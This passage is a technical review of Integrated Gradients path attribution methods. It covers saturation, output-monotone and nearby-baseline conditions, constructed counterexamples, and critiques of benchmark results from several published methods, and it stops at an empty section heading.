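The output can stay flat along most of an output-monotone path, since the condition only forbids it from falling. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much such flat stretches contribute to attributions in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). They split each straight path at the first point where the output had completed 90% of its total rise and computed the attributions for each part separately. The attributions from the two parts add up to the ordinary Integrated Gradients scores.

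They used 2,500 ImageNet images, a zero baseline and 200 integration steps, and attributed the logit of the labelled class. By completeness, the scores from the late part sum to only 10% of the total. Their average size, measured as the length of the vector of scores, was nevertheless larger than that of the early part:

| Network | Share of the path after the 90% point | Size of late scores relative to early scores | Cosine similarity of late scores to full scores | Cosine similarity of early scores to full scores |
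|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72% | 2.48 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 62% | 1.77 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| VGG-19 | 51% | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Even with the split at 99%, the late scores were larger on two of the three networks.

Large scores can have a small sum because positive and negative ones cancel. If two features increase together and their gradients are 5 and −5, the output doesn't change, but halfway along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) their scores are already 2.5 and −2.5. With saturation, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is zero where the output is flat, so that stretch adds nothing to the scores. With many features, the output can be flat along the path while the gradient remains large in other directions. *IG2* describes this effect as a mismatch between the directions of the path and the gradient.

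However, the late part may not be flat. The output could complete 90% of its net rise before the split, then overshoot to 150% and return to 100%. The late scores would still sum to 10%, but they would include a large gain and a large loss. The averages do not distinguish this case from a true plateau. Output monotonicity rules it out, because an output that never falls can change by only 10% after the split.

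Miglani and colleagues proposed keeping only the early part. They tested this by removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels in turn and measuring the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the early scores, 0.249 for the full scores and 0.157 for the late scores. The order was the same on the other two networks, and the early scores were also the least sensitive to small random changes in the input.

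The early scores equal the Integrated Gradients of the intermediate image at the split. On Inception-v3, the split was on average 28% along the path, so the truncated method typically explained an image much closer to the baseline than to the photograph. It ranked the photograph's pixels better on this test, but it satisfies completeness for the intermediate image rather than the photograph.

Using probabilities instead of logits can also reduce the contribution of a plateau, because softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by p(1 − p), where p is the class probability. This factor approaches zero as p approaches 1. Miglani and colleagues caution that using probabilities helps only when the model becomes nearly certain.

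### Weighting the path by how fast the output rises

Later methods keep the whole path but weight its parts differently. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) gives the general form, in which a non-negative function w(t) multiplies the gradient at position t. As with the weights of Kamalov and colleagues, the scores generally lose completeness because they sum to ∫₀¹ w(t) · (dF/dt) dt. Truncating the path is the special case where w is 1 before the split and 0 after it.

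In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) use the slope dF/dt as the weight, so flat stretches of the path contribute nothing, even if individual gradients there are large. They propose this as an axiom for path methods and claim that their method also satisfies the axioms of Integrated Gradients if the output never falls along the path.

The claim fails for completeness because the scores sum to ∫₀¹ (dF/dt)² dt. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2, the slope is 2 during the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so the score is 2 although the output rises by only 1. Linearity also fails, because multiplying the model's output by 10 multiplies the scores by 100. The argument in their appendix integrates over the output instead of position along the path, but the result is no longer a path attribution because it multiplies the gradients by changes in the output rather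 than changes in each feature.

A rising output still matters because, where the output falls, the negative slope reverses the sign of every contribution, so a feature that lowers the output gets positive credit. For x² − x from 0 to 1, this gives x an attribution of 1/3, although the total change in output is 0.

On 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, the method had the best result among five path methods in all twelve benchmark comparisons. In an ablation on ResNet-101 with evenly spaced samples, the weighting raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546 and lowered the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.135. The baseline, path and sampling were the same, so the improvement came from the weights. These tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they would not detect attributions with the wrong total.

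The method of Myana and colleagues splits each small change in output among the input features in non-negative shares that sum to 1. The scores therefore add up to the total change in output, and a step in which the output barely changes adds very little to any score.

This makes the scores less meaningful. Every change in the output along an output-monotone path is non-negative, so no feature can get a negative score, even if it counts against the class. The shares are also never exactly zero, so a feature that the model ignores still gets part of every change, which violates the dummy axiom. However, the method beat Integrated Gradients on insertion scores for all six ImageNet networks in the paper's main comparison.

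*EAP-GP* (2025) also addresses flat stretches, or saturation, in circuit identification, where researchers use gradients to score a model's internal connections instead of its input features.

### Scheduling the path by the model's predictions

The methods above do not control the model's output along the path. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts from a desired sequence of predictions and searches for inputs that produce it. The sequence leads from the model's prediction for the original input to a uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability and represents the absence of evidence. The search determines where the path ends, so the user does not have to choose a baseline image.

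The construction has four steps:

1. Take the square root of each class probability. The squares of these numbers sum to 1, so every prediction becomes a point on a sphere.
2. Draw the shortest arc from the model's prediction to the uniform one, and mark evenly spaced waypoints on it.
3. Starting from the input, repeatedly change the image so that its prediction moves towards the next waypoint. The direction of each change takes into account how strongly the predictions respond to the pixels, and a further term favours spatially smooth images. Caps limit the size of each change.
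4. Add up the gradients of the explained class's logit along the resulting path, and reverse the sign so that the scores run from the endpoint back to the input.

For the model's top class, the waypoints are output-monotone. Let p be the model's prediction, c the explained class, s the square root of c's probability along the arc, and θ the angle between the arc's two ends. On a great circle, d²s/dt² = −θ²s, so the slope of s only decreases, and s never rises if it doesn't rise at the start. The initial slope is zero or negative exactly when √p_c · Σⱼ √pⱼ ≥ 1. This holds when c is the most probable class, because √p_c is then at least as large as every √pⱼ, which makes the left side at least Σⱼ pⱼ = 1. The class's probability therefore never rises on the way to the uniform prediction. The method reports its scores in the opposite direction, along which the probability never falls.

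Other classes have no such guarantee. With predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the probability of the second class rises to about 0.357 and then falls to 1/3. Martino and Tschiatschek explain only the top class in their experiments.

The guarantee covers the waypoints, but the images may not reach them. Even without the cap on pixel changes, the final prediction on ResNet-50 had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 2.4 from the uniform distribution. A completely certain prediction over 1,000 classes has a divergence of 6.9. The cap reduced the integral's numerical error on all five networks tested, but it made the predictions follow the waypoints less closely.

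The schedule also does not control the logit, which is the output that the method explains, because adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the logits of two classes move from (3, 0) at the input to (5, 5) at the endpoint. The probability of the first class falls from 0.95 to 0.5, as planned, but its logit rises from 3 to 5. Attribution runs from the endpoint back to the input, so the probability rises along the path while the scores sum to 3 − 5 = −2.

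Completeness holds for the endpoint the search reaches, apart from numerical integration error. With the cap, this error averaged 1% of the change in the logit on ResNet-18 but 42% on ResNet-50.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on about 1,000 ImageNet images and six networks. FRInGe had better insertion and deletion scores than Integrated Gradients on all six networks, but Blur Integrated Gradients, which sharpens a blurred image step by step, did better still. They note that the test blurs images, which may favour Blur Integrated Gradients. FRInGe's clearest advantage was on a version of the insertion score that also measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence, where it ranked first on five of the six networks. They tuned FRInGe's settings on some of the same images, using insertion and deletion scores as part of the objective.

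The computation took 44 to 319 seconds per image, about 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. A faster variant groups all the other classes together and schedules only the probability of the explained class. On 64 images with Inception-v3, it took 0.6 seconds instead of 6.5 at matched settings, but its average completeness error was 48%, compared with 5.5%.

An ablation suggests that much of the benefit comes from smoothing. On ResNet-18, the score for attribution sizes was 0.597 for the full method, 0.399 without the smoothing terms, and 0.414 for a simple version that only followed the gradient towards each waypoint. The simple version also scored higher than the unsmoothed one on the other five networks. In one example, the simple version changed the model's predictions substantially while the images looked almost the same as the original, so a path can approach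 a uniform prediction without visibly removing the object. Every version followed the waypoints, so the experiment doesn't show whether scheduling the predictions improves the attributions.

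## Constructed examples in which the conditions conflict or do not suffice

The examples below use small functions, so readers can check by hand what each condition requires of the path and what scores result. In the first, a path satisfies every condition, but its scores still do not explain the prediction. In the others, a path that satisfies one condition must violate another.

### A short path on a flat stretch

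Take the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at the input x = 2, where the output is 1, and compare two baselines:

| | Baseline 1.5 | Baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the input | 0.5 | 2 |
| Straight and feature-monotone | Yes | Yes |
| Output along the path | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1, then stays there |
| Kinks crossed | None | One, at x = 1 |
| Shares a linear region with the input | Yes | No |
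| Attribution | 0 | 1 |

The path from 1.5 meets every condition. It is short and straight, the output never falls along it, the gradient is constant, and a single integration step gives the exact score. Weak dependence also holds, because the score is 0 for any baseline and input above 1. Of the two paths, only the one from 0 attributes the output to the feature, although it is four times as long and crosses a kink.

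Completeness requires the score of 0 because moving x from 1.5 to 2 does not change the output. But a user cannot learn from this score why the output is 1. On this function, the nearby baseline fails in the same way as the plain gradient.

Srinivas and Fleuret object that baselines make the attribution depend on an arbitrary choice. The objection applies here, because the attribution is 1 − x′ for any baseline x′ up to 1 and 0 for any baseline above 1. Their alternative, crediting the biases, avoids choosing a baseline but gives the feature no credit.

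Requiring the output to rise strictly would exclude the baseline 1.5, but a small change to the function would admit it again. If we add 0.01x to the function, the output rises strictly as x goes from 1.5 to 2, and the score is only 0.005 out of a total output of 1.02.

What is missing is a requirement that the baseline lack the evidence for the class. Choi and colleagues do state one, separately from their path conditions: the baseline should be less informative about the task than the image. This requirement pulls against the other two. Let g be the norm of the gradient at the input, ε the distance to the baseline and H a bound on the Hessian norm between them. The output can then drop by at most gε + Hε²/2, so a drop of Δ needs

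H ≥ 2(Δ − gε)/ε².

At a saturated input, g is close to zero. If g = 0 and the distance is the default 0.25, H must be at least 22.4 for the class probability to drop by 0.7. At a distance of 10, an H of 0.014 could be enough. A baseline for a saturated input therefore cannot be close and lack most of the evidence if the model also has low curvature on the way to it.

In practice, the baselines Choi and colleagues find do not lie on a flat stretch. Across six image classifiers, the model's confidence was on average 70% to 95% lower at the baselines than at the photographs, even though the two looked almost the same. The baselines' average distance from the photographs was 0.025 or less on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference that is zero for identical images.

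These baselines therefore have a low score although the object is still almost fully visible, much like the adversarial baselines that Sundararajan and colleagues warn against. The perturbation may remove whatever the model relies on, visible or not, but the drop in confidence alone does not establish this, because an adversarial perturbation would cause the same drop.

### Opposite demands on the baseline's output

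Akhtar and Jalwana want a baseline for which the model's output is nearly the same as for the input. The Integrated Gradients scores then add up to nearly zero, by completeness. Choi and colleagues want the model to be less confident at the baseline than at the input, so that the scores add up to a positive number.

Both papers appeal to weak dependence. Akhtar and Jalwana want the baseline to be in the input's linear region. Choi and colleagues cite them when describing matching the model's outputs as a way to satisfy "the crucial weak dependence property". But Choi and colleagues match the output of an altered model, which one training step is meant to make less confident about the image, so the target is lower.

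Weak dependence supports neither demand. Within one linear region, the outputs at the two endpoints differ by w·(x − x′), which can have either sign or be zero. The continuous two-feature function used earlier has weights (3, 1) wherever both features exceed 1, and its output at (4, 4) is 16. Three baselines in that region give:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
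| (3.5, 5.5) | 16 | (1.5, −1.5) | 0 |
| (3.5, 3.5) | 14 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| (4.5, 4.5) | 18 | (−1.5, −0.5) | −2 |

The first baseline would meet Akhtar and Jalwana's condition, and the second would meet that of Choi and colleagues. The two conditions conflict because equal outputs require the displacement x − x′ to be perpendicular to the weights, while the largest drop in output for a given distance requires a displacement parallel to them.

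The first row also shows a side effect of using an equal-output baseline. Both weights are positive, so lowering x₁ reduces the output, and the baseline must have a higher x₂ to keep the output equal. The second feature then gets a negative score, although raising it increases the output. In any region where all weights are positive, an equal-output baseline gives either at least one feature a negative score or every feature a score of zero.

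If a path is output-monotone and its endpoints have exactly equal outputs, the output must be constant along it, because it cannot fall back after rising. This is the case between 1.5 and 2 in the saturated example. Akhtar and Jalwana's scores can still have a non-zero sum, but only because their filter discards part of the path, which breaks completeness.

### A well on the straight line

Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 32·x₁(1 − x₁)·x₂(1 − x₂),

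with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The last term digs a well in the middle of the unit square and vanishes on its edges. On the diagonal the output is 2t − 32t²(1 − t)². After a slight initial rise it falls, reaches −1 at the midpoint and climbs to 2 at the end. Along the bottom and right edges, the output rises steadily from 0 to 2.

The two paths nevertheless give the same attributions, (1, 1). On each edge, the moving feature has a partial derivative of 1 throughout, so each feature scores 1. On the straight line, the features are interchangeable and their scores sum to 2, so each again scores 1. The descent into the well and the climb out of it cancel separately for each feature. A user who rejected the straight line because of the dip would therefore get the same answer from the path with a rising output.

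This depends on the well's symmetry. A lopsided well,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 60·x₁²(1 − x₁)·x₂(1 − x₂),

causes a similar dip, to −0.875 at the midpoint, and the edge routes still give (1, 1). On the diagonal, however, the score of x₁ is

1 − 60·∫₀¹ (2t − 3t²)(t − t²) dt = 1 − 60/60 = 0,

so x₂ gets the full 2. The dip is about as deep as before, but now the choice of path decides whether x₁ gets any credit. The size of a dip is thus a poor guide to how much it distorts the scores.

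Which answer is better depends on whether intermediate feature values are meaningful. If each feature is either absent or present, only the four corners matter. The function equals x₁ + x₂ there, so the well is irrelevant and (1, 1) is the natural answer. If the features are pixel intensities, a half-bright pixel is an ordinary input, so the model's behaviour between the corners matters too.

A method restricted to straight paths can still get a rising output by moving the baseline. In the symmetric example, the output rises throughout the path from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). This path is half as long as the original, and its scores are (1.5, 1.5). Their sum, 3, exceeds the model's output at the input because the output at the new baseline is −1, near the bottom of the well. The path now looks better on two conditions, but an unusually low output at the baseline doesn't mean the features are absent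 there.

Requiring the output never to decrease along the path doesn't determine a unique path either. For x₁x₂, the diagonal and both edge routes meet this requirement but give different attributions.

### Going round a ridge

If the straight line crosses a ridge, where the model's gradient changes abruptly, low model curvature speaks for a detour. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + r(x₁, x₂), where

r = max(0, 1 − 10·|x₁ + x₂ − 1|) · max(0, 1 − (x₁ − x₂)²/0.16).

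The ridge r has height 1 at the centre of the unit square. Its first factor makes it narrow in the direction of travel, and its second makes it end where the two features differ by 0.4. The diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is on the ridge from t = 0.45 to t = 0.55. The output rises to 1.25 at the midpoint, falls to about 0.30 and then rises to 1.

A detour through (0.75, 0.25), made of two straight segments, misses the ridge completely. The output there is just x₁x₂, and each feature's score is an area:

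| | Diagonal | Detour through (0.75, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Total variation of each partial derivative | 41 | 1 |
| Output never falls | No | Yes |
| Attribution | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 3/4) |

The detour is only 12% longer than the diagonal, the output never falls along it, and the gradient changes far less. But it gives one feature three times the credit of the other, although the two have identical roles and values. The mirror-image detour through (0.25, 0.75) reverses the split, giving scores of (3/4, 1/4). For this function, the diagonal gives the better answer despite its worse curvature. The ridge adds 1/2 to each feature's score on the way up and subtracts it on the way down, so the scores are what they would be without the ridge.

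Methods that preserve symmetry with a single monotone path can't take the detour. Lerma and Lucas proved that a strictly monotone path of this kind must stay on the diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's bent path doesn't help, because it becomes straight when all features move by the same amount. *Guided Integrated Gradients* is supposed to avoid steep regions, but if it moves tied features together, it goes straight over this ridge. In a model with more features, it could still delay the other features.

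Averaging the two detours restores (1/2, 1/2), but this requires a second path integral, and the diagonal already gives the same result. If the ridge stretched right across the square, no feature-monotone path could avoid it, because every path within the square would cross it and any path that left the square would take feature values outside the range between the baseline and the input.

The case for a detour is better if the sign of the last term is changed, which turns the lopsided well into a ridge. The diagonal then gives (2, 0), while the edges give (1, 1). Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight paths can produce flawed attributions, and replace them with geodesics, which are shortest paths under a distance derived from the model's gradients. They also propose an axiom that strengthens completeness by ruling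 out feature-wise cancellation, and prove that, under their distance, path attributions satisfy it only on geodesics.

For a model with one output, the simplest distance of this kind adds up every rise and fall of the output along the path. By this measure, the diagonal over the symmetric ridge has length 2.9. Each detour has length 1, the minimum possible, because the output differs by 1 between the endpoints. But every other path on which the output never falls also has length 1. Minimizing this distance therefore rules out the diagonal but leaves a tie between (1/4, 3/4), (3/4, 1/4) and many other attributions. An implementation needs another rule to break the tie, and that rule determines how much credit each input receives.

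Changing the path also cannot remove every kind of cancellation. For 2x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions (2, −1), where the second is negative because increasing x₂ lowers the output.

### Which conditions go together

In the table below, "permits" means that the first condition can hold with or without the second.

| First condition | Relation | Second condition | Reason or example |
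|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Implies | Feature-monotone path | Each feature moves in one direction |
| Straight line | Permits | Output-monotone path | The well |
| Straight line | Permits | Low model curvature | The ridge |
| Straight line inside one linear region | Implies | Zero model curvature along the path | The gradient is constant |
| Straight line inside one linear region, lower output at the baseline | Implies | Output-monotone path | The slope is constant and positive |
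| Proximity | Permits | Shared linear region | A boundary can lie between two close points |
| Shared linear region | Permits | Proximity | Regions can be large |
| Shared linear region | Permits | Weak dependence | The scores still contain the displacement |
| Equal outputs at both ends | Excludes | Output-monotone path, unless the output is constant | The output would have to fall to return to its starting value |
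| Proximity and low model curvature, at a saturated input | Exclude | Much lower output at the baseline | The bound gε + Hε²/2 |
| Avoiding a symmetric ridge on the diagonal | Excludes | Straight line; equal credit from a single monotone path | The detour |

Two of the three implications require the whole line to lie in one linear region. Path integration is least useful in that case, because the score is just the gradient times the displacement.

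### What complete and linear methods can fail to reveal

There is reason to doubt that a better combination of conditions would solve the problem in these examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) proves that any complete and linear attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients or the Shapley-based method SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when a user tries to infer certain facts about a model's behaviour. These include how the output responds to changes near the input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person would have to change to get a different decision. The result requires only a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks.

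Three one-feature models show how this can happen. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a user sees the score of 1 and has to judge whether raising x slightly would raise the output. If the user answers "yes" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

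Every path gives the same score here because there is only one feature. The proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* likewise uses an additive function, for which the path is irrelevant. The example therefore also applies to methods such as Guided Integrated Gradients, which the theorem as stated does not cover because they are not linear.

Output monotonicity looks more promising at first. It excludes the third model, whose output climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls. But we can replace that model with

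ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2.01),

which agrees with the first model all the way from 0 to 2. Raising x to 2.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers this one's to 0.92. Since the two models are identical along the path, they both meet any condition on the output or gradient there, or both fail it. They also have the same gradient at the input.

Proximity can avoid the theorem's result, because the theorem assumes a fixed baseline outside the range of values the user is asking about. With a baseline of 1.9, the three models in the table get scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which reveal their slopes. The pair that diverges at 2.01 still gets identical scores. A baseline of 2.1 distinguishes them, with scores of −0.1 and 0.08, but by completeness these scores equal f(2) − f(2.1), so the user could have run the model at 2.1 and skipped the integration. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature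 Attribution* similarly concludes that, once the user has defined the task, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

Low curvature helps in a different way, provided that it extends beyond the path, as Choi and colleagues ask. Let a be the average of feature i's partial derivative along a straight path of length d, and let H bound the Hessian norm both along the path and just past the input. Raising the feature by δ then changes the output by at least

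δ·(a − H(d + δ)/2).

If a exceeds H(d + δ)/2, the output must rise. For a = 0.5, d = 2 and δ = 0.1, H must be below about 0.48. If the baseline is instead at a distance of 0.25, H must be below about 2.9. The bound doesn't contradict the theorem, because it excludes the sharply bending models that the theorem relies on. But the user has to know H, and the gradient at the input gives a stronger guarantee, δ·(g − Hδ/2), where g is the feature's partial derivative there, without requiring a baseline or a path.

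The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that give up completeness. One such method is the plain gradient, which has weak dependence and gives the correct slopes of 1, 0 and −1 for the three models in the table. But it doesn't show that the output rose by 1 in all three cases, and it gives the same answer for the two models that separate at 2.01.

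## Benchmark tests of methods that choose a nearby baseline

The constructed functions show how a nearby baseline can fail, but not how often this happens in a network trained on photographs. Three methods choose a separate baseline for each image and justify the choice by proximity or weak dependence. Their inventors all report better benchmark scores than Integrated Gradients gets from a black baseline. The baselines themselves have little in common:

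| Method | Baseline | Distance from the input | Model's output at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Path Integration | Training photographs from the input's cluster | No limit | Loosely similar logits |
| Logit matching | Blurred copy of the input, adjusted | At least δ in every pixel value | Nearly the same logits |
| UNI | The input plus a small perturbation | Exactly 0.25 by default | Lower confidence |

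Only UNI bounds the distance between baseline and input. In the other two methods, "near" means that the model's outputs are similar.

### Local Path Integration

Yang and colleagues assume that images with similar outputs mostly use the same linear piece of the network. Their method has an offline stage and a stage for each image:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its logits.
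2. Group the logits into clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. They used nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. Divide each cluster into smaller ones, keep the image closest to each centre, and weight it by the share of images it represents.
4. To explain a new image, find its cluster and draw 20 baselines from that cluster's representative images.
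5. Compute one gradient at a random point on the line from each baseline, multiply it by the displacement, and average the results.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so each of nine clusters holds on average about 140,000 images, the equivalent of about 110 classes. The baseline for a photograph of a beagle could well show another animal, and its pixels need not resemble the photograph's at all.

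Yang and colleagues tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and allowed each path method 20 gradients or steps per image. They compared it with Expected Gradients, which draws its baselines at random from the training data, and with Adversarial Gradient Integration, which integrates from an adversarial example to the input. The scores are areas under the curve of the model's output, as a fraction of its original value:

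| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-34 insertion | ResNet-34 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

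Local Path Integration has the best score of the path methods in every column, but it never leads the runner-up by more than 0.016. The plain gradient has a much better deletion score on ResNet-34, although Yang and colleagues write that Local Path Integration consistently outperforms all the related methods. The deletion score for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-34 may be a misprint, because it is worse than the score for a random order and identical to the method's insertion score on VGG-16.

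The paper also introduced a measure called Diff-ID. When a test removes pixels, the output may drop because evidence is missing or because the damaged image is unlike those the network was trained on. Diff-ID compares two equally damaged copies of the image. One keeps a share of the highest-ranked pixels, the other keeps an equal share of the lowest-ranked, and the image's mean value replaces the rest. The score is the output for the first copy minus the output for the second, and the area under this difference across all shares gives a single number. In the written definition, the deletion step, which makes the second copy, removes the least salient pixels. That would make the two copies identical, so Yang and colleagues must mean the most salient.

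Suppose that the two halves of an image contribute 3 and 1 to the output, and that blanking either half lowers the output by another 0.5 because the result looks unnatural. The output is then 2.5 if only the first half is kept and 0.5 if only the second is kept. The difference is 2, the same as without the penalty. The penalties don't cancel if they differ, for example if blanking an object disrupts the network more than blanking the sky. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure still depends somewhat on the shift away from natural images.

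If both tests fill in missing pixels the same way, the area under Diff-ID equals the insertion score minus the deletion score. A random pixel order should then score about zero, as it does in the table. Local Path Integration scores 0.312 on VGG-16 and 0.290 on ResNet-34, compared with 0.263 and 0.267 for Expected Gradients. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, scores 0.214 on VGG-16 and 0.312 on ResNet-34, the highest on ResNet-34 if the printed deletion score is right.

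The comparison with Expected Gradients is the closest to a controlled test, because both methods use 20 training images and one gradient for each. But Local Path Integration both restricts the baselines to the input's cluster and picks representative images that cover the cluster evenly. Covering the data evenly reduces sampling noise whether or not the images come from one cluster, which could explain why Local Path Integration with 5 baselines outperformed Expected Gradients with 20.

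Sampling the whole training set just as evenly would separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues varied the number of clusters on ResNet-34 and saw "a certain level of consistency" in the results. They present this as a strength, but if the number of clusters matters little, the restriction to a neighbourhood may also matter little.

### Matching the logits while changing every pixel

In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, Akhtar and Jalwana build a baseline from the image itself. They want the model to give it nearly the same logits as the image, although every pixel value must differ by at least δ:

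1. Blur the image.
2. Move each pixel value up or down by a small fixed step, in the direction that brings the prediction closer to the one for the original image.
3. If a value is still within δ of the original, push it a further δ away.
4. Clip the values to the valid range, and repeat from step 2 until the logits match closely enough.

The minimum difference is meant to prevent zero displacements, which would leave pixels without credit, but the algorithm as printed doesn't always do this. If the step for a black pixel is towards a darker value, the algorithm pushes the pixel further in that direction, and clipping then returns it to black. Its displacement is therefore zero, as it would be with a black baseline.

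The full method uses three baselines with different amounts of blur, 150 steps in total, and the filter for valid path features. Akhtar and Jalwana measured the insertion score minus the deletion score on 2,500 ImageNet images:

| Method and baseline | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Gaussian noise | 0.2997 | 0.4128 | 0.1609 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.3711 | 0.5042 | 0.2532 |
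| Integrated Gradients, average pixel value of the image | 0.4653 | 0.5493 | 0.3387 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.4004 | 0.5171 | 0.2727 |
| Filter, black baseline | 0.3809 | 0.5112 | 0.2552 |
| Filter, one matched baseline | 0.5254 | 0.6192 | 0.3602 |
| Filter, three matched baselines | 0.5311 | 0.6228 | 0.4023 |

The filter makes little difference with a black baseline. Switching to one matched baseline accounts for about 90% of the total gain on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and 70% on VGG-16, where using three baselines also helps.

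A much simpler baseline, the image's average pixel value, gives Integrated Gradients 59% of the full method's gain over a black baseline on ResNet-50, 38% on DenseNet-121 and 57% on VGG-16. This baseline contains no object and need not be close to the input or match its logits. Black is therefore a weak comparison, and outperforming it is little evidence about weak dependence.

A single matched baseline still scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the average value, but the cause could be the blur, the matching or the minimum difference. Running Integrated Gradients from the blurred copy alone would help to separate these causes, but the published comparison does not include that run. Blur might help for a reason unrelated to the theory, because insertion tests often start from a blurred image, which gives an advantage to baselines that resemble it.

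Akhtar and Jalwana also report that their percentage gains are larger for less confident models. Percentages exaggerate this pattern, because every method scores lower on a less confident model. Across three sizes of ResNet, the absolute gain falls from 0.160 to 0.133 and 0.119 as average confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.75 and 0.64.

The gains were smaller on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, ranging from 0.025 to 0.076. On ImageNet, the method also did better on Sensitivity-N, which zeroes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of each set's scores. Akhtar and Jalwana offer the results as evidence that their theoretical insights help, and say they do not aim to set records on disputed metrics. However, the metrics cannot show that the insights are correct, because a baseline in a different linear region could get the same score.

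Benchmark rankings also differ between the two papers, although Akhtar is an author of both. In the tests of Local Path Integration on VGG-16, Adversarial Gradient Integration clearly beats Integrated Gradients, with a difference between insertion and deletion scores of 0.300 against 0.203. In the later paper it does slightly worse than Integrated Gradients, with 0.242 against 0.253. For that comparison, Akhtar and Jalwana had removed a thresholding step from Adversarial Gradient Integration to put it on equal terms. If such a detail can change the order of two methods, a lead of a few hundredths is weak evidence for a theory.

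### UNI and the search for an "unlearned" input

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *UNI*, define the absence of features through the network's own training loss. They first make the network worse at recognizing the image, then look for a nearby image to which the original network responds in the same way:

1. Change the network's weights by a step of length 1 in the direction that most increases the loss on this image.
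2. Perturb the image slightly and take ten gradient steps to make the original network's prediction for the perturbed image match the altered network's prediction for the unperturbed one. The search minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.
3. After each step, rescale the perturbation to a length of 0.25.
4. Use the perturbed image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients on the original network, with 15 steps.

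The altered network only supplies the target for the search. The attribution explains the original network, so its scores satisfy completeness up to numerical error.

Choi and colleagues presented the method in an oral session at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Their test of output monotonicity uses Spearman's rank correlation between position on the path and confidence in the class. The correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. These are the averages and spreads over ImageNet images:

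| Network | UNI | Integrated Gradients | Blur Integrated Gradients | Guided Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 ± 0.22 | 0.69 ± 0.46 | 0.57 ± 0.58 | 0.45 ± 0.48 |
| EfficientNet-v2-S | 0.95 ± 0.26 | 0.28 ± 0.62 | 0.34 ± 0.61 | 0.38 ± 0.44 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 0.76 ± 0.38 | 0.77 ± 0.49 | 0.46 ± 0.49 |
| VGG-16 | 0.94 ± 0.29 | 0.69 ± 0.47 | 0.60 ± 0.54 | 0.46 ± 0.48 |
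| ViT-B/16 | 0.89 ± 0.40 | 0.71 ± 0.40 | 0.27 ± 0.65 | 0.44 ± 0.47 |
| Swin-T | 0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.88 ± 0.33 | 0.88 ± 0.48 | 0.45 ± 0.47 |

UNI has the highest average on every network. Guided Integrated Gradients moves each feature in only one direction, but its averages are only 0.38 to 0.46. The straight line is also feature-monotone, and its average drops to 0.28 on EfficientNet. So in trained networks, too, a feature-monotone path is often not output-monotone.

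The correlation ignores the size of a fall, which makes low values hard to interpret. Suppose that over ten points the confidence rises to 0.999 by the fourth and then falls by 0.0001 at each of the other six. The correlation is only 0.32, although the confidence stays almost constant after its initial rise. Long paths from a black baseline often have such plateaus. Guided Integrated Gradients moves features with small gradients first, so its path may have a flat stretch at the start. The method's low correlation shows that the confidence often fails to rise from one point to the next, but not that it falls far.

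### Why a short path scores so well

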